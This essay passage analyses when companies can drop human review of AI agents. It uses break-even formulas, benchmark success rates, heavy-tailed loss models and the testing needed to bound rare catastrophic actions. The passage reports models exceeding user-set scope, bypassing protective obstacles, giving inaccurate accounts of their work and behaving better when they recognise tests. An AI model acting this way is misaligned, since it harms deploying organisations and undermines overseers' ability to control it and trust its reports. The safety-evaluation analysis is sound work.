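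The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing at each point the next check that gives the lowest total. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85–90%. Starting from the end of step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 3, then none until the end.

The team tested the schedules with 48 people, using simulated agents so that everyone met the same mistakes. Shopping tasks had eight steps at 87.5% accuracy per step, image editing had 12 at 91%, and Overcooked had 16 at 93%. Because errors compound, each agent had only about a one-in-three chance of completing its task. With the scheduled checks, people finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came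 late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

The saving is probably smaller in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, every trial in the comparison contained a mistake, and when an agent makes none, extra checks only take up time. Second, 78% of the measured time was the agent carrying out steps, not the person checking or looking for errors. Someone who does other work while the agent runs loses less from a restart, and more from an interruption, than the measured time suggests.

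Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time. It treats an email to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file as a step to redo. At $100 an hour, the average saving of 36 seconds is worth about $1, so a schedule that saves this time could easily lose more than it saves if it lets one such error through. They suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, and leave the wider range of costs to future work. Their model covers *p* in the break-even equation in detail but has no term for *q*.

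### Work where task success decides

So far, ordinary failures have looked cheap when someone notices them soon and can check the work for less than it costs to do. A lot of office work doesn't meet these conditions. A sales forecast with a wrong growth rate looks much like a correct one. The mistake may not be found until months later, after other people have based a budget on the forecast, and the only sure way to check the forecast may be to redo it.

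Take an analysis that would cost $1,600 for a person to do, about two days' work. (These figures are illustrative too.) A mistake that a reviewer catches costs $100 to fix. One that surfaces after colleagues have relied on it costs $2,600, so *D* is $2,500. This is still an ordinary failure, but there is now more work to redo. Review takes half an hour and costs $50. With the other values from the running example, the limits are:

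*p*\* = $50 / (0.8 × $2,500) = 2.5%

*q*\* = $50 / (0.5 × $500,000) = 1 in 5,000

For an agent with *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000, ordinary failures cost four times the break-even budget and catastrophic actions cost a twentieth of it. The company has to keep the reviewer, and making catastrophic actions rarer would not change that. Ordinary failures are the binding limit here if the agent commits more than 125 of them for every catastrophic action, compared with 6,250 in the original example.

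Reviewers miss silent errors too, which makes review less valuable. If a half-hour review catches only a tenth of the mistakes, *p*\* rises to 20%, and the $50 review prevents only about $27 of losses per task. Without review, ordinary failures cost $260 per task and catastrophic actions cost $5, so whether the agent is worth running depends almost entirely on *p*.

Checks that cost nearly as much as the work lead to the same place. If a person would charge *h* for the task, retrying with a perfect check is cheaper than employing that person only when (*a* + *k*)/*s* < *h*, or:

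*s* > (*a* + *k*)/*h*

If the agent's attempt at the $1,600 analysis costs $20 and checking it costs $50, the agent has to succeed only about 4% of the time to break even. If the check takes a full day and costs $800, it has to succeed 51% of the time. If checking means redoing the whole analysis, no success rate is high enough, and the agent saves money only if the company uses its work unchecked.

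This is a strong case that task success is the limiting factor, and I think it would be hard to rebut for this kind of work.

However, the case depends on the errors staying expensive, and an agent that only writes forecasts may be unable to delete or publish anything. By contrast, the software agent in the running example has tests that catch many of its mistakes within minutes, but its credentials let it destroy a database.

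### How often current agents succeed

The best-known measure of task success is METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent runs. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts success from the human time. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error.

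Those margins are wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left that could show its limit. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

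A 50% success rate is of little use for removing review, as the critic Gary Marcus objects, and he points out that there are no data at 95% or 99% (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). METR does publish an 80% horizon, which the technology writer Ramez Naam puts at four hours for Mythos Preview (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). If the 50% horizon is about 16 hours, a curve of METR's type through both points implies that the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the task's length. The running example allows at most 12.5% failures, which means odds of seven to one, and the agent would reach those odds on tasks of about 2.3 hours. It would reach 99% success on tasks of just under ten minutes.

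These are rough extrapolations, and the second is especially doubtful. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds in a company's own work, splitting a half-hour job into ten three-minute jobs may barely lower the failure rate of each piece, and the agent would have to get all ten right.

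Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an automated classifier to judge how agents did on tasks from the company's researchers. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also doesn't show how many of the successes would have failed without help, since an intervention could be a rescue or a small change of direction.

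In November, a follow-up also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Even for monitoring, the failure rate was 21%, well above the running example's limit.

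Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. On his figures, differences in how time is measured explain part of the gap between the benchmarks and real work, but not all of it. METR's human experts were new to each task, and someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so a 16-minute task at OpenAI could count as much longer on METR's scale.

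METR's newest results also suggest that success depends on how easy the work is to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Errors in work like this are expensive to find, so agents seem to be weakest where an ordinary failure costs most.

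None of these measurements includes the cost of a failure or the rate of catastrophic actions. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that they are scored automatically and that very few penalize mistakes.

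## What rare irreversible actions cost

A failed task costs about the same each time, so a company can work out *D* from a few months of timesheets. The average loss from a catastrophic action, *L*, is harder to estimate. The running example puts it at $500,000, but individual losses could be far smaller or larger. An agent might delete a database that staff can mostly rebuild from old invoices for $15,000, or it might publish every customer's medical records, which could cost many millions. The break-even equation uses the average over all such cases, and a few of the largest may account for most of that average.

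### Why the average is hard to pin down

A common model for losses of this kind is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss *m* and an exponent α. The probability that a loss exceeds some amount *x* is:

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)ᵅ

With an exponent α of 1, a loss is ten times less likely to exceed a threshold ten times higher. With an exponent of 1.5, it is about 32 times less likely, so very large losses matter less. For a minimum loss *m*, the average loss is α·*m*/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or below. If α is 1 and the minimum is $10,000, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 add about $23,000 to the average. Losses between $100,000 and $1 million add the same amount, as does every tenfold band after that, so the total grows without limit.

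The table uses that $10,000 minimum, which is illustrative, and takes *r* and *d_c* from the running example.

| Exponent | Median loss | Losses above $1 million | Average loss | Limit *q*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $15,900 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1.1 | $18,800 | 1 in 158 | $110,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1.02 | $19,700 | 1 in 110 | $510,000 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 1 in 100 | infinite | none |

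The median catastrophe costs between $15,900 and $20,000 in every row, while the average ranges from $30,000 to infinity. The running example's average of $500,000 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.02, and lowering the exponent to 1.01 would double that average.

Past incidents are a poor guide to the average loss. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1 and a company has records of 20 catastrophic actions. Losses above $1 million account for 63% of the true average, but there is an 88% chance that none of the 20 was that large. If none was, the recorded average would be around $41,000 instead of the true $110,000, and a limit based on it would be nearly three times too loose.

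Estimating the exponent is no easier. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of incidents, so 20 incidents give a 95% range from about 0.6 to 1.6. The average loss could then be anywhere from $27,000 to infinity. Ruling out an exponent of 1 would take around 465 incidents. Pooling incidents across companies would supply more cases, but large losses reach the news and small ones often don't, which would make the estimated average loss too high.

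An agent's losses may not follow a Pareto distribution, because backups, legal limits on damages or the size of the company's business may cap the largest losses. The Pareto model is useful mainly as a warning that a long list of ordinary-looking incidents is little help in estimating *L*.

### How small risks add up

A rate of 1 in 50,000 sounds negligible, and for a single task it is. The probability of at least one catastrophic action in *n* tasks is:

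1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

At *q* = 1 in 50,000, this comes to 18% after 10,000 tasks, 63% after 50,000 and 95% after 150,000. A company whose agent does 200 tasks per working day gets through 50,000 in about a year.

At a rate of one catastrophic action per 50,000 tasks, the company in the running example breaks even by removing review, provided the agent makes no ordinary mistakes. Over 50,000 tasks, the company saves $250,000 on review and expects one catastrophic action. Review would have had a one-in-two chance of stopping that action, which is also worth $250,000. The company still faces a 63% chance of catastrophe within a year, so it has to be able to pay for the loss.

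Running more tasks also makes very large losses more likely. Suppose 10,000 companies each run 50,000 such tasks a year, and the loss distribution has an exponent of 1.1. Together they can expect about 10,000 catastrophic actions that year. Half of those cost less than $19,000, but there is an even chance that the largest exceeds $60 million. A single company can go for years without a loss near that size, but an insurer that covers all 10,000 should expect one.

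These figures assume that one agent's catastrophic action doesn't make another's more likely. But copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a badly worded update to a popular tool could cause thousands of them to make the same mistake at about the same time. The expected number of catastrophes may be no higher, but many would happen together, so backup firms and lawyers would have more work at once and insurers would have more claims to pay.

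### Is the possible loss unbounded?

Karpathy called the possible damage from software "almost unbounded", which still means finite. If the expected loss were infinite, *q*\* would be zero, and no agent with any chance of a catastrophic action could work without review.

If a catastrophic action counts as an infinite loss, an agent can't be allowed to work even with review, because reviewers who stop half of these actions still leave an infinite expected loss. The same reasoning rules out human engineers, since an engineer with the same production credentials has some chance of deleting the same database. Yet companies hand out such credentials every day. Treating the loss as infinite rules out all of these options, so it can't help anyone choose between an agent and a reviewer.

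A result in climate economics shows how easily infinite losses can arise. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in a future that climate change may have impoverished. Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible warming from limited data, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly, roughly as it does in a Pareto distribution. In the utility function economists commonly use, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman multiplied value by probability, summed over all the futures and got an infinite total, a result he called the dismal theorem. He made the total finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, rather than concluding that people should give up everything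 they have, and found that the answer depends heavily on where that minimum is set.

The same thing can happen with an agent. Someone who is 99% sure that the tail exponent is 1.5, but leaves a 1% chance that it is 1, will calculate an infinite expected loss, because 1% of infinity is infinite.

Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special conditions: a very fat tail, strong aversion to risk, and a society that cannot learn and act in time. He also objected that the utility function implies people would pay any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of losing all consumption, which is not how people behave. His point about learning applies to agents only in part. A company can limit the number of catastrophes by switching its agent off after the first, but the first may already be the largest.

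One way to avoid the infinity is to compare the agent with a person doing the same job. Suppose an engineer costs $40 more per task than the agent, makes equally many ordinary mistakes, and takes a catastrophic action once in 200,000 tasks. If *L* is $500,000, the unreviewed agent is cheaper as long as it takes a catastrophic action less than about once in 12,000 tasks. As *L* grows, the $40 saving matters less, and this limit approaches the engineer's own rate of 1 in 200,000. Even someone who believes the damage has no ceiling can therefore use the rule that the agent must be at least as safe as the person it replaces.

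This is probably the best answer to the worry about unbounded harm, but few companies know how often their engineers do irreversible harm. The rule also assumes that the agent's catastrophes are no worse than the engineer's, but an agent may delete many things before anyone notices. An agent that does forty times as much work at the engineer's rate of catastrophes per task will cause forty times as many catastrophes, although the company also gets forty times as much work done.

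Another way to get a finite average is to cap the loss, since no company or country can lose more than exists. With an exponent of 1, a cap of $10 billion gives an average of about $148,000. Raising the cap a hundredfold to $1 trillion increases the average only to $194,000, so the exact cap hardly matters. It matters more when the tail is heavier, and with an exponent of 0.8 the same change raises the average from about $750,000 to $1.95 million.

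A company will be tempted to set the cap at its own assets, since it cannot pay more than it has. This is again the problem described in Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. With an exponent of 1.1, a company with $1 million expects to pay about $47,000 per catastrophic action, while the average damage to the people affected is $110,000. The company's own *q*\* is then 1 in 4,700, but the limit is 1 in 11,000 when everyone's losses are counted.

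Shavell pointed out that such a company also has too little reason to buy liability insurance. At *q* = 1 in 50,000, full cover at a fair price would cost $2.20 per task, while an uninsured company expects to pay 94 cents. The extra $1.26 would protect other people. This supports making insurance compulsory, or letting only companies with enough assets run agents that can do this much harm. Compulsory insurance works less well if the insurer can't see how carefully the company runs its agents, because a fixed premium gives the company no reason to take care.

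### Fixed maximum rates

Safety engineers often set a maximum rate for catastrophic failures instead of estimating the average loss. In guidance to its rules for large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each fault a limit of one per billion hours.

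The figure of one billion therefore applies to each kind of fault, not to the whole aircraft. People who quote it as a standard for AI can easily miss this. The figure also rests on a comparison with past performance, like the comparison between agent and engineer, and on a guess that there are about a hundred kinds of fault. An agent can go wrong in far more than a hundred ways, and nobody has a list of them.

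IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels", each ten times stricter than the one below. At level 4, a system that operates only in emergencies, such as an automatic shutdown valve, may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The level's range extends to 1 in 100,000, which Rabanser and colleagues give as the requirement. These limits apply to the protection rather than the hazard, so for an agent they are closer to a standard for the reviewer than to a limit on *q*. Even level 1 allows at most one failure in ten, so the running example's reviewers, who miss half of all catastrophic actions, would not qualify at any level.

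A fixed maximum rate still assumes a value for *L*, but doesn't state it. If the company in the running example allowed one catastrophic action per billion tasks, it would be acting as if the average loss were $10 billion, the loss at which a $5 review breaks even at that rate. That limit would be absurdly strict for an agent that edits marketing pages, but it might be about right for one that controls a power grid. Anyone who proposes a maximum rate should be willing to defend the loss it implies.

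Fixed rates have practical advantages. A regulator can apply one to a company that would otherwise count only the losses it can pay, and nobody can loosen the rate by arguing that the worst case is unlikely. The main difficulty is showing that an agent meets the rate, since confirming a very low rate requires testing the agent on a very large number of tasks.

### Measuring harm separately from failure

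Rabanser and colleagues based their study of AI agents on this engineering tradition. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and the 26 usable airline tasks, five times each. A language model checked the airline runs for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and letting the customer talk the agent out of a policy.

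The judge graded each violation as low, medium or high in severity, scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and counted only the worst violation in each task. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. It weighs harm in the same way as *q*·*L*, but the severity scale is very compressed, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. If the first agent's violations are $50 billing errors and the second's are $500,000 data leaks, each of the second agent's violations costs ten thousand times as much, and the average cost per task is $2 for the first agent and $5,000 for the second.

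For a related reason, it makes sense that the team left safety out of the overall average, which covers consistency, robustness and predictability. If safety were an equal fourth part, an agent whose safety score fell from 1.00 to 0.99 would lose only 0.0025 overall, and could make that up by taking its steps in a more consistent order across runs. In *New Paper*, an account of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a more modest reason, which was that they were still working out how to measure safety.

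Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks. Safety and calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved noticeably, but consistency did not. The improvement in safety is some evidence against the idea that harm falls more slowly than ordinary failure. But high-severity violations persist, according to Princeton University's summary of the findings.

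The study can't establish how common the worst violations are. Each model had 130 ordinary runs on the airline tasks, far too few to detect an event that happens once in 50,000. The judge is a language model and makes mistakes. The team also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software around the model) and excluded deliberate attacks, so the results don't cover harm provoked by outsiders.

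In the same early account, the three researchers estimated that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines of accuracy, and doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. Those nines measure task completion, and at three nines ordinary failures would use less than 1% of the running example's budget, so the cost of redoing work hardly justifies the requirement. It makes more sense as a stand-in for *q*. If every catastrophic action also showed up as a failed task, which is not always the case, an agent with three nines would stay within the limit of 1 in 50,000 as long as no more than one failure in 50 was catastrophic.

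### The case that catastrophic actions bind

Developers have strong reasons to reduce ordinary failures, because customers notice them, they lower benchmark scores, and an agent that finishes more tasks sells better. Catastrophic actions are so rare that most customers never see one, and they barely affect benchmark scores. So *p* could well fall quickly while *q* falls slowly or not at all. If that happens, catastrophic actions will eventually be the binding limit for any agent with enough access to do serious damage, even if ordinary failures are the limit today.

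Reducing task failures could also make catastrophic actions more common. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle fails many tasks and does little harm. Training it to persist will raise its success rate, but some obstacles, such as a missing permission or a locked file, are there to prevent harm, and a persistent agent may bypass them. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks and takes a catastrophic action in 1 of 100,000. In the running example, it uses 0.90 of the budget, so the company can remove review. A more persistent version fails only 2% but takes a catastrophic action in 1 of 40,000. It uses 1.41 times the budget, so the company has to bring the reviewer back even though the agent completes more tasks.

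Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, which in late September 2026 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could carry on without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

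OpenAI held back the release of a model that failed less often, despite strong competition, because of what the model might do without permission. This is the best single piece of evidence that the risk of catastrophic actions limits deployment. Jain described the choice as a trade-off and told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

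Most unauthorised actions probably do no irreversible harm, though. The press reports give no rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can use the result in the break-even equation. The agent's inaccurate reports may have mattered as much as the scope problem, and a reviewer who relies on them will miss botched work as well as dangerous actions.

More capable models don't always exceed their authority more, either. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model before GPT-6.1, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did more unauthorised harm in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. Because GPT-6 Astra did better than its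 predecessor in one test and worse in another, a good result in either is weak evidence of a low *q*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to establish stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that involve work as an agent. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

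If GPT-6.2 stays within scope as well as GPT-6 did, a developer that makes this a condition of release can undo a setback within weeks. That weakens the claim that *q* is bound to lag behind *p*. But OpenAI reports a return to roughly the earlier level, and adding another nine of reliability would take a tenfold improvement. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than it does at work.

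## How much testing it takes to know each failure rate

A company has to estimate both *p* and *q* in the break-even equation from the tasks its agent has done. A few dozen tasks can be enough to estimate *p*, but they are almost useless for estimating *q*, because an agent that will eventually delete the customer database may work for years first with a record that looks the same as a safe agent's.

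### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes *n* tasks without a catastrophic action. If the tasks are independent, an agent with rate *q* has a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ of producing such a clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For a small rate, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so:

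upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the company in the running example needs 3/0.125 = 24 clean tasks to support a *p* below 12.5%, and 150,000 clean tasks to support a *q* below 1 in 50,000. At 200 tasks per working day, the agent gets through 24 tasks in about an hour and 150,000 in three years.

Each failure along the way raises the number of tasks needed:

| Failures of that kind | Tasks to support *p* below 12.5% | Tasks to support *q* below 1 in 50,000 |
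|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 38 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 315,000 |
| 3 | 62 | 388,000 |

An agent with *p* = 5% will probably fail at least once in 24 tasks, but the company can run more. If the agent fails five times in 100 tasks, the upper bound on *p* is about 10%, and 100 tasks are half a day's work.

Good agents also often fail the test for *q*. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 tasks without a catastrophic action. It would need a rate of about 1 in 1.4 million to have a 90% chance. The test is harder when ordinary failures use part of the break-even budget. At *p* = 5% they use 40% of it, so *q* has to be below about 1 in 83,000, and supporting that takes 250,000 tasks without a catastrophic action.

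Published tests are far smaller. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, had 130 airline runs per model. Even a perfect record on that many separate tasks would show only that *q* is below 1 in 43.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first one.

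Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program they analysed, the trend reached the required rate only after 23 fixes, and the 23rd bug would take some 340,000 years to appear. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, which then vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent failures would coincide. Several AI agents voting on each action could have the same weakness.

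Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian reasoning, which combines a prior belief with the test results. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. They would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving even odds of a billion more.

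Littlewood and Strigini also had data on how slowly reliability grows. As engineers fixed faults in one military command system, the estimated time to its next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. That is nearly 12 times the testing for less than four times the reliability. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. This is one program, but they had seen the pattern consistently, and it counts against Karpathy's view that every nine takes the same amount of work.

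Standards bodies responded to these limits differently. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

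A limit of 1 in 50,000 is much less strict than one in a billion, and testers can run agents in parallel. If a task takes an hour, 1,000 copies can do 150,000 tasks in under a week. At $1 per attempt, that costs $150,000. Someone also has to examine each run for harm, which adds $750,000 at $5 a run. Removing review saves the company in the running example at most $250,000 a year, so the test would take more than three and a half years to pay for itself. An automatic check would be cheaper, but if it detects only half of the catastrophic actions, the company needs twice as many clean tasks. A developer that sells the agent to thousands of companies could afford the test more easily.

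*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, showing it takes about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

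*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. It also matters little at 5 billion miles, because cars 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 43 deaths over that distance.

Driverless cars have since covered much of that distance. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, and were adding over 4 million a week. At that pace they would have passed 275 million around July. They had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The company's figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. The 95% upper bound for three crashes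 is about eight, which is still 84% below the human figure.

This is strong evidence, although Waymo did the analysis itself. Waymo uses public crash reports so that other researchers can repeat the comparison, and acknowledges that no data on human drivers match its own perfectly. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had two or three deaths over 220 million miles, so even a record with none could be luck. Waymo's record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's argument that test drives could not supply the evidence before release, because Waymo's miles come from a working ride-hailing service.

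AI developers could collect evidence the same way. If 10,000 companies each ran 50,000 tasks a year, they would complete 150,000 tasks within a few hours. But the companies would have to notice catastrophic actions and report them, and a company that has lost its customer records may not want to report it.

### Why a clean test record may not carry over

The rule of three assumes that the tested tasks are a random sample of the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress this condition, noting that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

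Companies usually test agents by running a fixed set of tasks repeatedly. Suppose one real task in 10,000 involves a backup folder that is really a link to the live database, and the agent deletes the database in one of every five such tasks. That situation alone gives a *q* of 1 in 50,000. A test set of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of not including such a task. If it doesn't include one, running the set 150 times would produce 150,000 clean runs but no information about this danger.

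OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason to fear that an agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and is always careful in those. Of 150,000 clean runs, only 15,000 then show how it behaves at work, which supports a *q* below 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50,000. The company doesn't know what fraction of tests the agent recognises, so it can't tell how many extra runs would make up for this. Drawing test tasks from real work and removing obvious signs of a test would help, but testers can remove only the signs they know about.

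Even good evidence may soon be out of date. In the seven weeks that OpenAI took to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent doing 200 tasks per working day would complete about 7,000, enough to support a *q* below about 1 in 2,300. A company that starts counting again with each new model may never have enough evidence to support a lower rate. If it carries the old record over, it assumes that the new model is no worse. A new model changes far more than a fix does, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only running the program for a long time afterwards can give confidence in the fix.

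### Ways to learn from fewer tasks

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a company can count them sooner. When RAND published its report, Bishop (2016) posted *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* to a mailing list for safety engineers. The post suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take only about a million miles. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from being fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to drive in the same range of conditions as people, and as often in each condition as people do.

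For an agent, a near miss might be an attempt to delete live data that a missing permission blocked. If one near miss in 100 would otherwise end in catastrophe, a *q* of 1 in 50,000 corresponds to one near miss in 500 tasks, and 1,500 tasks without a near miss are enough. But the company has to know that ratio, and it can change. In Waymo's human benchmark, about one injury crash in 17 is serious or fatal. For Waymo's own cars the ratio is roughly one in 50, though three serious crashes are too few to measure it precisely. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted nine serious ones, an overestimate of the risk. For an agent, the same method could underestimate the risk if the developer trains away the small violations that testers see often and leaves the rare large ones.

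A company can also concentrate its tests on dangerous situations. If 1% of tasks involve changing live data, and catastrophic actions happen only in those tasks, the catastrophic rate within that group has to stay below 1 in 500. Again, 1,500 clean tasks from that group are enough. But this assumes that the other 99% of tasks never lead to catastrophic actions. If their rate is just 1 in 100,000, they add about half of the limit for all tasks to the overall rate, and the company would need to test hundreds of thousands of them to find out.

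In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply a related method, importance sampling, to language models. They create an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers much more often. They sample from that version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and those 50 have an average weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 1 in 10,000. They report estimating probabilities of that order with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

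The method fails if the unsafe version rarely takes a route to harm that the original does take. An unsafe model might delete files on purpose, while the original deletes them by mistyping a folder name. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which focuses on agents that run for long periods without oversight, calls this problem under-coverage. A few samples then get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They periodically use signals from inside the model to shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in harm. Their estimates were more efficient and more reliable than those from direct sampling. Their method depends on these signals, so it puts less effort into a dangerous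 answer that looks harmless halfway through.

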